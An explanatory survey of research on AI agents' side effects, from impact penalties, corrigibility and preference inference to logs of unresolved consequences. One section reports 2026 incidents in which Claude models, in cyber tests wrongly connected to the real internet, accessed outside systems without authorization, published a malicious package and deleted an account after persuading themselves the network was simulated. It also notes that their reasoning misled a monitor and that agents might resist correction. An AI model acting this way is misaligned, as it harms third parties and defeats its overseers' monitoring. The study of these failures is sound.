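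An assistant also needs an accurate model of how people behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains why, using a robot that helps someone build one of several possible shapes. The robot's conclusions depend on the person's whole policy, not only on the move it sees. If the person places a block to the side, the robot can learn nothing from this unless it has some idea of where they would have placed the block for a different shape.

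A person may not have a single true goal for the robot to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the robot in an assistance game assumes a person has a utility function and is uncertain only about which one. A passenger, for example, may have no exchange rate between arriving a minute earlier and splashing a pedestrian. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people who have to choose between options they cannot compare may choose differently each time, which a robot will mistake for irrationality. They propose letting people leave such options unranked.

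An agent that preserves its own ability to serve many goals may still take away a bystander's ability to pursue their own. For example, a delivery robot that parks across a doorway loses no options, since it can move away at any time, but a person inside cannot get out. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines this kind of harm to bystanders and notes that research on side effects has typically focused on passive things such as broken objects.

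### Whether the agent would accept correction

In the server example with p at 1/2, an agent that keeps the logs and waits can expect a total of 4.64, while one that prevents the correction can get at most 4. An agent that is uncertain about its goal therefore has a reason to welcome correction, and this is one of the best arguments for building goal uncertainty into agents.

But in the delayed-specification game, nothing the agent does can delay or prevent the correction, so the game cannot show that the agent would act on this reason. Turner and colleagues warn that real agents might stop people from correcting them, or might move too far away for people to reach easily. An agent that is wrongly confident about its goal also sees little value in correction. If the agent in the backup example is certain that the user wants the deletion, the user's refusal will look like a mistake to it.

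Gains in ability also count as benefits under the theory, so an agent that finds a stray password has a reason to keep it. AUP's penalty on such gains therefore does not follow from the theory. Turner and colleagues say they have not derived AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution to their game. In their view, choosing a baseline and deciding whether to count gains is still "more of an art than a science".

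In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes keeping the safety terms separate. An agent is *corrigible* if it is open to correction and shutdown. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in every environment where it can tamper with its own reward and receives positive reward in some states that people consider catastrophic. Nayebi instead uses five scores, in strict order of priority, for deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The impact score is a version of AUP for agents that cannot see the whole state. It measures how much an action changes the average value the agent expects for each auxiliary goal.

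This proof doesn't quite refute the case for goal uncertainty. An agent with an accurate distribution over goals would not give a positive reward to states that people consider catastrophic. But nobody can guarantee an accurate distribution, and separate terms offer some protection if the distribution is wrong. They can also prevent useful actions. In Nayebi's scheme, any impact above a certain minimum outweighs the largest possible gain on the task, so the agent could never make an omelette if breaking eggs counted as such an impact.

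### Preferences implicit in the state of the world

If designers cannot write down a good distribution over goals, the agent might infer one from its surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a robot usually arrives in a place where people have already been acting for some time, so the condition of the place is evidence of what those people care about.

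Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 2% chance of knocking it over each day. The vase then has about a 13% chance of surviving 100 days. If the robot starts with even odds on whether the person cares, and a person who cares never breaks the vase, an intact vase after 100 days raises the probability that the person cares to about 88%. Shah and colleagues' algorithm works similarly. For each possible reward function, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways the person might have acted that lead to the state the robot now sees. It then chooses the reward function that makes this state most likely, after accounting for any prior beliefs, and combines that function with the robot's task.

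They compared this method with relative reachability and with a simple penalty for any change from the starting state.

| Test | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on a direct route | spares it | spares it | spares it |
| Toy train that moves by itself | breaks it to stop it moving | spares it | spares it |
| Apple trees and a basket with two apples, no task given | does nothing | doesn't harvest | harvests apples |
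| Train that needs a battery, task doesn't mention it | lets it run down | lets it run down | replaces the battery |
| Vase far from the person's usual route | spares it | spares it | breaks it |

The battery test shows the main advantage of inferring preferences over penalizing impact. Using up a battery is irreversible, so both penalties discourage it. The robot that infers preferences observes that one battery is gone and the train is still running, and infers that the person wants this change.

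The last row shows the main weakness. A person who never goes near a vase will leave it intact whether or not they care about it, so the robot can't infer from the intact vase whether they do. The robot did spare this vase when it didn't know where the person had started, because it then considered starting points from which the person could have broken it.

The method also needs a reasonable estimate of how long people have been acting. If the robot overestimates this, an unbroken vase becomes stronger evidence that someone cares about vases, but two apples in a basket become evidence that people don't want apples much. Shah and colleagues gave the robot a perfect model of how the environment works and a hand-written list of features to consider, both of which they describe as unrealistic. They also note that people value some things that no one's actions produced, such as the oxygen in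 the air.

The effects of a robot's own earlier actions could also mislead it. If it leaves the front door open one day and applies the same reasoning the next, it may conclude that the household likes the door open. To avoid this, it has to know which parts of the present state it caused.

### Asking which things may change

A more direct way to find out what people mind is to ask them. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018) divides the features of an environment into those the agent knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The agent treats the uncertain features as forbidden until the user permits a change. It therefore always follows the best policy it knows to be acceptable, and asks questions only to find a better one.

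Asking about everything would soon exhaust the user's patience. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. It could cross a clean carpet, move one of two boxes, or take a longer way around. Every route except the one across the carpet also involves opening a door. A third box and another door are irrelevant because the robot's best route would never involve touching them, whatever the user permitted. The algorithm finds such features and leaves them out.

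It then chooses questions by *minimax regret*, which means minimizing the largest loss that could result from asking the wrong question. Suppose the robot may ask only one question, and permission to cross the carpet would save 6 minutes while permission to open a door would save 4. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have allowed the door, a loss of 4 minutes. If it asks about the door, it could lose 6 minutes in the same way, so it should ask about the carpet. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets, this method beat a simpler, greedy one most clearly when many features were relevant and the robot could ask about only some of them.

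Zhang and colleagues also consider features that the agent may change as long as it restores them by the end. This solves the problem of the open door without a baseline. If the user says that the door may be open during the errand but not afterwards, the robot has to close it. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, deals with an agent that starts without an acceptable policy. The agent asks the user about as few side effects as possible until it finds such a policy or proves that none exists.

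This approach adds a separate rule to planning under uncertain goals. An agent that maximizes expected reward would cross the carpet if the user probably didn't mind, but Zhang and colleagues' agent will not cross it without permission, even if the chance of an objection is 1%. The rule doesn't depend on the agent's probabilities being right, but it leads to more questions and longer detours. Lindner and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent uses an impact penalty to identify high-impact plans and asks its designer about them instead of avoiding them.

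Even a patient user can answer only the questions the agent asks. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete model of its environment and is uncertain only about what the user permits. They mention that an open door might let the cat escape. An agent whose model includes doors but no cat can ask whether it may leave the door open, but not whether the cat may go out.

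## Consequences missing from the agent's model

An agent can fail to foresee the effects of its action in two ways. It may not know which of several outcomes will occur. For example, a robot that props the front door open may not know whether there will be a draft. Or the agent's model may leave out an outcome entirely, which is called an *omitted consequence*. If the robot's model leaves out the possibility that the cat will escape, the robot can't assign a probability to it, as it can to a draft.

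Suppose propping the door open saves effort worth 5, and there is a 10% chance of a draft that does damage worth 10. The robot values the plan at 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 4 and goes ahead. But its model leaves out a 2% chance that the cat escapes, which would be a loss of 1,000 to the household. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so the plan is really worth 4 − 20 = −16. Studying drafts more closely might show that the true chance of one is 9.7%, but this would only raise the robot's estimate from 4 to 4.03, because refining the probabilities in its model can't account for a consequence the model leaves out.

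An impact penalty doesn't help if the agent computes it from the same model. Let φ(s) be the part of the world state s that the model represents. The penalty is then

λ · d(φ(s); φ(s′))

If the actual state and the baseline differ only in whether the cat is at home, φ(s) and φ(s′) are identical, so the deviation and the penalty are both 0, however large λ is. Relative reachability counts only states that the model contains, and AUP measures only what the agent could achieve according to the model, so neither penalizes the agent for losing the cat. Uncertainty about the user's goals makes no difference either, because none of the goals the agent considers involves a cat.

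A penalty for changing the environment can still protect the cat by accident, even if the robot's model omits the cat. If the model includes the door, leaving it open counts as a change, so a robot that closes doors to keep its penalty low also keeps the cat in. This is perhaps the best argument for penalizing change in general, since many things a model omits depend on things it includes. But the size of the penalty reflects only the importance of the door, so the robot may leave it open when the time saved outweighs the penalty.

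### Why models leave things out

John McCarthy pointed out in 1977 that nobody can list every condition an action needs in order to work. This is the *qualification problem*, a relative of the frame problem. To cross a river in a rowing boat, for example, you need unbroken oars that fit the rowlocks and a boat that doesn't leak, and someone can always think of another condition. McCarthy proposed letting a program assume that nothing prevents the action unless it has evidence that something does.

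The qualification problem concerns whether an action will succeed, while the *ramification problem* concerns its indirect effects, such as the cat's escape. In practice the two overlap. The rule "opening the door is harmless" needs endless qualifications about cats, toddlers, burglars and so on. An agent can get on with its work by assuming that none of them applies, but that assumption also leads it to overlook the cat.

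Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute side effects largely to agents having incomplete models. Designers find it hard to foresee side effects, agents end up working in places unlike those where they trained, and people's preferences vary and are difficult to learn. An agent can cause trouble even if its objective is right. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles got stuck behind seagulls that wouldn't move. The cars' model lacked the information that they could edge forward to startle the birds, which their developers later added.

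Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties:

| Property | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | mild to safety-critical | a car splashes pedestrians, or misses a construction worker's hand signals |
| Reversibility | whether anyone can undo it | a painter can cover marks on a wall, but nobody can unbreak a vase |
| Avoidability | whether the task is possible without it | every road to the destination has puddles |
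| Frequency | common or rare | a box dirties rugs, in a house full of rugs |
| Stochasticity | certain or a matter of chance | a robot that slips scratches the wall 20% of the time |
| Observability | how much of it the agent can detect | a robot has no sensor that would pick up the scratch |
| Exclusivity | whether it stops the task | dirt on a rug doesn't stop a robot from delivering a box |

Observability (whether the agent can detect a side effect) and exclusivity (whether the side effect stops the task) matter most for consequences missing from the agent's model. When a side effect stops the task, someone will look for the cause. If a cat slips out while a robot carries in boxes, the task continues and the escape may go unnoticed. Even when a robot can detect a change, such as a scratch on the wall, it may not know that anyone minds.

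Several remedies, including relative reachability and AUP, depend on the agent's model already containing whatever the agent might damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe two that require less of the model. In one, the agent uses people's feedback to learn a penalty that grows with the severity of the side effect, though it may never observe the side effect itself. It then looks for the policy with the smallest expected penalty among those that give up no more than a fixed amount of task reward, called the *slack*. In the living room, the detour around the vase reduces the reward by slightly less than 0.02, so the robot would take it with a slack of 0.02 but not with a slack of 0.01.

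The robot only has to connect the penalty with driving through a certain corner, so it doesn't need a concept of vases. But if the vase is there only on some days, a robot that cannot detect vases will either avoid the corner unnecessarily or sometimes break the vase. Feedback can also be expensive to collect, biased or late. Because the method puts the task first, Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it unsuitable for safety-critical side effects.

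The other remedy, *environment shaping*, changes the agent's surroundings instead of the agent. A user might move the vase to a shelf so that the robot can safely take the direct route without knowing about vases. The user must know what the robot is likely to damage and be able to rearrange the room. The method works poorly if the robot's software changes often, because the user has to work out the new risks each time.

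### Learned models

Programmers have traditionally written both planning models and goals by hand. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that this offered some protection against side effects, because someone who has to write down what happens when a robot drives into a vase will probably remember to mention the vase in the goal. When an agent learns its model from data, nobody has to think through such effects, and the person who sets the goal may not know what the model contains.

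Users may fail to rule out a side effect for several reasons. A user may not know that the model has a term for vases, or may misunderstand a term, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". The model may wrongly treat a side effect as impossible, so a user who trusts it sees no need to rule the side effect out. People without training may expect the system to fill gaps in its instructions with common sense, as a human assistant would. If the model has no term for a side effect, even a user who foresees it has no direct way to tell the agent to avoid it.

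Learned models can also reduce the problem. A general-purpose model may have a very large vocabulary, including things no user would think to list, and a planner can check whether a plan changes any of them. This works only if the learning process keeps facts that are irrelevant to the task. Klassen and colleagues therefore want researchers to put more effort into learning an action's effects beyond those a particular goal requires.

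In their example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The truck's only goal is to reach the factory, but its model includes which squares are oily and that oil obstructs the animals. A planner can therefore count how many of the animals' possible goals each plan makes impossible, and it finds a plan in which the truck cleans up a few squares. A simpler planner could minimize the number of facts that change, but it would not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. The researchers wrote both the oil and the animals' goals into the model by hand. If they had left out the oil, the planner would have had no reason to make the truck clean it up.

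An agent that considers other agents' goals can catch harm it would miss by checking only its own options, as with the delivery robot parked across a doorway. But it can still miss changes in what people know. Suppose a software agent moves a shared report to a tidier folder. Everyone can still open the report, but they now have a false belief about where it is, so somebody may decide it was lost and write it again. An agent can predict this only if its model represents people's beliefs as well as their files.

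### Leaving room for the unknown

Economists have studied how people make decisions when they suspect there are outcomes they haven't thought of. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add a catch-all outcome, "none of the above", to the known ones. In their theory, a state specifies the outcome of every available action. With two actions and two known outcomes, there are 2² = 4 states. The catch-all raises this to 3² = 9, and in five of them at least one action leads to something the decision maker cannot describe. The decision maker assigns probabilities to these states and a utility to the unknown outcome. That utility is high for people who find the unknown exciting and low for people who fear it.

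In the cat example, a catch-all with a probability of 0.02 and a utility of −1,000 would restore the missing loss of 20. But nothing in the robot's model supplies these numbers. Karni and Vierø's theory connects a person's choices with their attitude to the unknown, but doesn't specify what that attitude should be. The numbers also have to differ between actions. If the robot subtracts 20 from every plan, the ranking stays the same and it still props the door open. It needs a way to tell which actions are more likely to have unknown results, such as checking how often it has done something similar before.

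An agent might estimate the chance of a surprise from how often it has been surprised before. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) considers a decision maker who samples objects, some of a kind never seen before, and who may revise the chance of novelty even after drawing a familiar one. Similarly, if 2 of a robot's last 100 errands ended in something its model didn't contain, 0.02 is a reasonable first guess for the next errand. But this estimate doesn't show how bad the surprise would be, and the robot can count only the surprises it notices.

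Once the cat has escaped, the robot has to add a new possibility to its beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot do this, because an outcome with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that a new outcome should take its probability from the old ones in proportion. In *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), the rule appears as

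π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F)

Here π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities before and after the discovery, and E and F are any two events the decision maker already knew about. Suppose the robot gave a probability of 0.9 to nothing happening and 0.1 to a draft. If it now gives 0.02 to the cat's escape, and only one of the three can happen, the other two fall to 0.882 and 0.098, so nothing happening is still nine times as likely as a draft.

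The rule doesn't specify how much probability the new outcome should receive. It also fails if the discovery is evidence about the old outcomes. A robot that discovers a cat in the house should also raise its estimate of the risk to the vase, since cats knock things over. The more general rule in *Unforeseen Evidence* allows for this by combining the new possibilities with ordinary updating. Both rules apply only after someone has discovered the omission, so neither can prevent harm that occurs before then.

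Sometimes an agent's model includes both an action and a harm but not the connection between them. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but not that the bowls helped spread it. Adding a catch-all "none of the above" outcome would not have covered this, because yellow fever was already one of the listed outcomes.

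### Planning for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that is wary of anything unprecedented. It considers many models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as it acts. At every step, the agent

- takes the most probable models until they cover more than a fraction β of its total belief, such as 95%;
- finds the policy with the best expected reward in the worst case among those models;
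- follows that policy or lets a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe, choose the action. It defers more often when the mentor might earn much more, and always defers when every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

Let E be any event that has never happened, such as the cat's escape. Let μ be the true model of the world, and let μ_E be an identical model except that it gives a reward of 0 forever once E happens. Until E happens, μ and μ_E predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities, c_E, doesn't change. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps μ_E among the models it considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor, without needing to be told what E is.

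Theorem 11 makes this precise. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ))

where w(μ) is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model. Suppose w(μ) is 0.1 and μ_E starts out a thousandth as probable as μ. For this formula to guarantee 99% safety, β has to be at least 0.999999, so the agent must plan for the worst across all but a millionth of what it believes. Letting the mentor act for a while beforehand would help, because the true model would gain probability in the meantime.

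This protection greatly restricts the agent, because good events can be unprecedented too. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not cook a household's first omelette unless the mentor did. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that the chance of deferring falls towards zero, but they have no bound on how long this takes. The protection also stops covering an event once it has happened, so if the mentor lets the cat out once, the agent may let it out again.

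The most important condition for Cohen and Hutter's result is that the true model is among those the agent considers. They meet it by allowing an enormous set of models, but acknowledge that the agent is tractable only if the set is very simple. Their result is very useful against harms the designers failed to list, but it doesn't help if all the agent's models leave out the thing that would be harmed, such as a cat.

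### When an agent dismisses the evidence

Even when an agent's model includes a possible consequence, the agent can still cause harm if it talks itself into dismissing that possibility. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

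Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. Test environments often include realistic details, so realism was not clear evidence that a target was real. Anthropic revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluding that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

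In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, a public repository of Python software. It had considered the harm early on, noting that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and unacceptable, but it then decided that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of these outputs came from real systems, whereas the original had clearly recognized only about 1% as signs of the real internet during the incident.

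Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added clearer signs of a real network. These signs raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. An unambiguous statement that the network was live stopped it from publishing by the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

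In one follow-up test, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. Even a 2% chance of a harm of 1,000 units is an expected harm of 20, which would be hard to justify for a test exercise. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic approach would not reliably have helped. Suppose an agent considers only two models, "simulated" and "real", and β is 0.97. It takes "real" into account at 5% but drops it at 2%. Their guarantee assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly, so it can fail if the agent rationalizes its doubts away.

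The other three models made different mistakes:

- **An internal research model** tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped after recognizing a real company's name, but did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** knew that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. What it left out was the question of permission, which it raised in 1.5% of replays. A notice that access was prohibited cut the share of replays in which it acted on the target from about 69% to 23%.
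- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** tried to give up eight times after its task became impossible, but a second configuration error prevented it. It then treated outside machines as part of the exercise.

Anthropic found no single cause, but suggests that models may lean towards believing they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 31%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. It is hard to know how often this would happen in the real world, because the models in this test were right to think their surroundings were simulated. The reasoning can also mislead a monitor. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged about 1% of its actions, but flagged about half when it saw only the actions and results.

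The incidents left several things behind in outside systems. The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. It ran on 15 machines, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security companies that check new software. Elsewhere, the models deleted a user account, left a remote-control script and changed a system's settings. They also obtained passwords and personal data, and deleting a package or script does not make that information private again.

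Anthropic began its search on July 23, found the first three incidents the next day and notified the affected organizations on July 27, according to its July account. The two organizations it could reach had not noticed anything, although the earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began working with them on repairs. It found the fourth incident, from January, only in August because its first search had missed some transcripts. By September 9, it had notified everyone affected. Some of these consequences therefore went unresolved for months. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated has no reason to report or restore an account it deleted, so a list of unfinished repairs would have to include changes that the agent considers imaginary.

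## Keeping a record of consequences that remain open

A *record of open consequences* lists the effects that an agent has caused but not yet settled, and the condition for closing each one. One of Anthropic's models deleted a user account, and that deletion would stay on the list until somebody restored the account.

Suppose an agent that handles complaints for an online shop should refund a customer €40 for a cracked lamp, but types €400. The table shows the agent's entry when it sends the money and two days later, when the shop's bank statement arrives.

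| Field | When the agent sends the refund | After the statement arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | €400 to the customer, outcome unknown | the customer has €360 too much |
| Cause | the agent's refund command | the agent's refund command |
| Evidence | none yet | the statement, and the email that approved €40 |
| Closing condition | the approved amount has left the account exactly once | the shop has €360 back, or a manager writes off the rest |
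| Responsible | the agent | the accounts department |
| Deadline | 2 days | 30 days |

The agent opens the entry before it sends the refund command. If it sent the command first and crashed before opening the entry, the payment might go unnoticed. A crash after opening the entry but before sending the command would leave an entry without a payment, which is easy to clear up. The entry stays open after the payment company accepts the refund, because the money may never arrive or the refund may have been wrong in the first place.

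The agent compares the statement with the approval email and finds that the amounts differ. It has no right to take money out of the customer's account, so it rewrites the entry, makes the accounts department responsible for it and asks the customer to return €360. She sends back €350 and explains that her bank charged €10 for the transfer. A manager accepts this, and the agent closes the entry but keeps it on file.

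The closing condition exposed the agent's mistake because it referred to the approved amount, so the agent did not have to notice the mistake when it made it. If the agent had copied the amount from its own command, the statement would have matched and the entry would have closed with the customer still overpaid.

### Effects that nobody can fully reverse

What counts as settling an effect depends on whether anyone can reverse it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, distinguish three classes:

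- **Reversible** effects have a reliable way back, such as an earlier version of a file.
- **Compensable** effects leave a loss that people can limit and measure, such as the hours of work needed to repair a code repository.
- **Excluded** effects allow neither credible recovery nor credible measurement in advance. Leaked data is an example, and an agent should need explicit approval before risking it.

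An effect can change class over time. The shop may be able to reverse the refund by cancelling it in the first few minutes. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise their work while it is under way, gives a settled financial transaction as an example of an irreversible action. Bindschaedler and colleagues put irreversible transfers among the excluded effects. But the shop knows who has its money and how much she owes, so the overpayment seems compensable even after it settles, though it would not be if the €360 had gone to an untraceable account.

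Many side effects cannot be reversed exactly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact reversal. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. The paper's draft list of 536 tools for AI agents classes 203 as doing more than reading, and only 31 of those as exactly restorable. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools, including all 31, and judged only 2 to be exactly restorable. These numbers are rough, since Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, but they suggest that most entries in the record will need a closing condition other than exact reversal.

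Restoring an earlier state can erase work that others have done since. In tests on text files, Waghmare and Sufi found that putting back a saved copy erased whatever a colleague had written after it was saved. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work if it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also removed a row that someone else had added. An impact penalty based on distance from the starting state would count this as a perfect repair. The closing condition should therefore describe the state to restore and require that later work be preserved.

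Restoration can't be the closing condition for an excluded effect. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that modify themselves, includes an undo function that restores the agent's own state but cannot take back what others have already seen. If an agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the entry might close once the customer knows and the shop has asked the stranger to delete the message. The customer has not got her privacy back, but the agent has nothing useful left to do.

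### Compensation from databases to language models

A *compensating action* makes up for an effect that nobody can literally undo. The idea comes from databases. A database *transaction* is a group of changes that must either all happen or all fail, and the system usually locks the data involved until the transaction ends. A transaction that takes hours can therefore hold up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting long transactions into a series of short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each with a compensating transaction Cᵢ. They called such a series a *saga*. The system guarantees that it will run either the whole series

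T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or part of it followed by the matching compensations in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose an airline flight has 100 reservations, a saga adds one, and two other customers then book seats, making 103. To cancel its reservation, the saga must subtract 1, which leaves 102. Restoring the old total of 100 would erase the other two bookings. Compensation thus undoes an action's effect without returning the database to its earlier state.

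Sagas also need a record, so the system writes each command to a log before carrying it out. After a crash, it looks for sagas that the log shows as started but not finished, and compensates for their completed steps. A compensating transaction can itself fail, for instance because of a bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest trying an alternative version or having a programmer repair it, and the saga stays pending in the meantime. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz later formalized compensation in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*.

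*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. When different agents book a flight, a hotel and a train, the system stores the details of each booking, a compensating action such as cancelling it, and a graph of which bookings depend on which. If the flight booking fails, the system uses the graph to find and cancel the hotel and train bookings too. The traveller may still have to pay cancellation fees, so the compensating actions may not fully undo the bookings.

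Chang and Geng tested the system on planning problems in March 2025. In one, a family had to replan Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay, and Claude 3.7 dropped the requirement that somebody stay home while the oven was on. This illustrates why an agent might need a record outside its working memory, though newer models may make this kind of error less often. The problem involved no real bookings to cancel, so it provides little evidence that compensation works.

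A saga's log would not have shown that the refund was wrong, because the system treats a saga as finished once its last step is complete, and the refund went through without an error. Sagas were designed to clean up after interrupted work. In a record that also covers mistakes in finished work, the conditions for closing an entry need to depend on the outcome.

Rollback mechanisms are still unusual in research on language-model agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information from one task to the next. It found that 269 dealt with retrieving stored information but only 27, about 6%, had any rollback mechanism. The number of systems that can repair damage is smaller still, because the 27 include systems that only restore the agent's own memory or compensate for an unfinished workflow. The survey is selective and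 does not cover the whole field. STRATUS, one of the newer designs, has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions and can revert them, according to *POLAR* (2026).

### What recent systems keep track of

Several systems from 2026 keep lists of unresolved items, but most list what the task still needs, not what the agent has damaged.

*From Trace to Fix* (Huang and Lim, 2026) describes a system for agents that have gone wrong partway through long tasks. The system keeps a list of *residual obligations*, which are task requirements that lack supporting evidence or depend on something unfinished. It records the version number of the files each piece of evidence depends on. If a file changes, the evidence expires and the requirement returns to the list. A language model estimates what each available check or repair would achieve, and an ordinary planning algorithm searches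 two steps ahead and picks one. The system rebuilds the list after each action.

In 120 cases where every method received the same verified information about the fault, agents using this system completed 67.5% of the tasks, compared with 35.0% for agents that simply carried on. Without the structured list, they completed 52.5%. The list seems to account for a good part of the gain, though a simpler method that saved some of its budget for repairs reached 61.7%.

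Such a list can miss damage that doesn't affect the agent's task. In one of Huang and Lim's examples, an agent had to recover records from a damaged database. A routine command to read the database deleted a log that held six of them, and no error appeared. The missing records count as a residual obligation because the task requires them. If the log had belonged to another project, its loss would not have appeared on the list. Huang and Lim acknowledge that unobserved side effects are a weakness.

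*ADF-EA*, the design for assuring that an agent's physical actions have taken effect, keeps two kinds of item open: actions whose outcome is still unknown, and conditions the agent established that no longer hold. A device's acknowledgement of a command is not enough to close either kind. Suppose a robot opens a cabinet to put an object inside. If the door swings shut before the robot puts the object in, the robot may open it again, and the first opening stays recorded as a success. If the robot puts the object in but receives no evidence that it is there, it may look again but must not repeat the action.

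The researchers compared ADF-EA with their own reproductions of two published checking methods on a simulated device. In 14 test conditions where the task was possible, ADF-EA always finished with adequate evidence and never sent a forbidden command. The other methods finished with adequate evidence in 9 and 12 conditions, and both sent forbidden commands in some tests. ADF-EA tracks only what the task specification lists as relevant, so it would not record a scratch on the cabinet as an open consequence unless somebody had included scratches in the specification.

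*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) deals with false beliefs in an agent's memory rather than open consequences. For example, a coding agent may have a note that a project branch is unprotected, although the rules have since changed. Before the agent overwrites that branch, StateWise changes the notes one at a time to find which ones affect the agent's plan. It then verifies those notes, asking the developer if necessary, and corrects any that are wrong. It keeps the old value on file with the evidence against it. On 150 coding tasks with corrupted notes, this raised the share of correct outcomes from 38.7% to 93.3%. A record of open consequences needs similar upkeep, since a colleague may have resolved one without telling the agent.

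Bindschaedler and colleagues come closest to tracking damage. Before an agent may take a certain kind of action, its operator registers a contract that specifies what the action may affect, how to recover, which losses the contract covers, what evidence counts and when each step is due. The operator also locks up a sum of money, the *bond*. If the action goes wrong, recovery comes first, and the bond then pays for some or all of the remaining loss.

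In a simulation of faulty database operations, agents with recovery alone left 5,000 units of harm uncompensated, while those with bonds left 2,470. Just over half of this difference arose because the bonded system carried out a different set of actions, which caused less harm to begin with. Payments covered the other 1,198 units, moving the loss from the customer to the operator without undoing it.

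| System | What it keeps open | Would it catch the overpaid refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Sagas (Garcia-Molina and Salem; Chang and Geng) | steps of an unfinished workflow | only if a check fails before the workflow ends |
| Residual obligations (Huang and Lim) | task requirements without current evidence | if the correct amount is a stated requirement |
| *ADF-EA* | relevant effects that are unknown or no longer hold | if the specification includes the correct amount |
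| StateWise (Peng and colleagues) | nothing; it corrects stored beliefs | no |
| Bonded recourse (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | losses that a contract covers | if a contract covers overpayments |

If the unusual payment led the customer's bank to freeze her account, none of these systems would list the frozen account unless its designers had thought of that possibility.

### A separate memory can serve an ordinary planner

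An agent may lack a list of open consequences. If the designer adds one to the agent's state, the planner that chooses the agent's other actions can also decide when to deal with each entry, so the list doesn't need its own decision procedure.

Let s be the state of the world as the agent sees it and o the list of open entries. The best achievable value V then satisfies

V(s, o) = maxₐ [ r(s, o, a) + γ · Σ p(s′, o′ | s, o, a) · V(s′, o′) ]

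where the sum covers every possible next state s′ and next list o′. This is the standard equation for a Markov decision process, with a larger state. Actions can add entries to the list or close them, just as they can move boxes.

The larger state matters because two situations that call for different actions can look the same without it. Suppose 1 refund in 200 is €360 too high, and that following up costs €2 of staff time and recovers €180 on average if there was an overpayment. If an agent cannot tell which refunds were wrong, following up every refund loses €1.10 per refund on average, since it costs €2 and recovers €180/200 = €0.90. Its better policy is to follow up none, so the shop never gets its money back. An agent with an accurate record follows up only the wrong refunds and gains (€180 − €2)/200 = €0.89 per refund, averaged over all refunds. Both agents use the same planning method,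 and the second does better only because it has more information.

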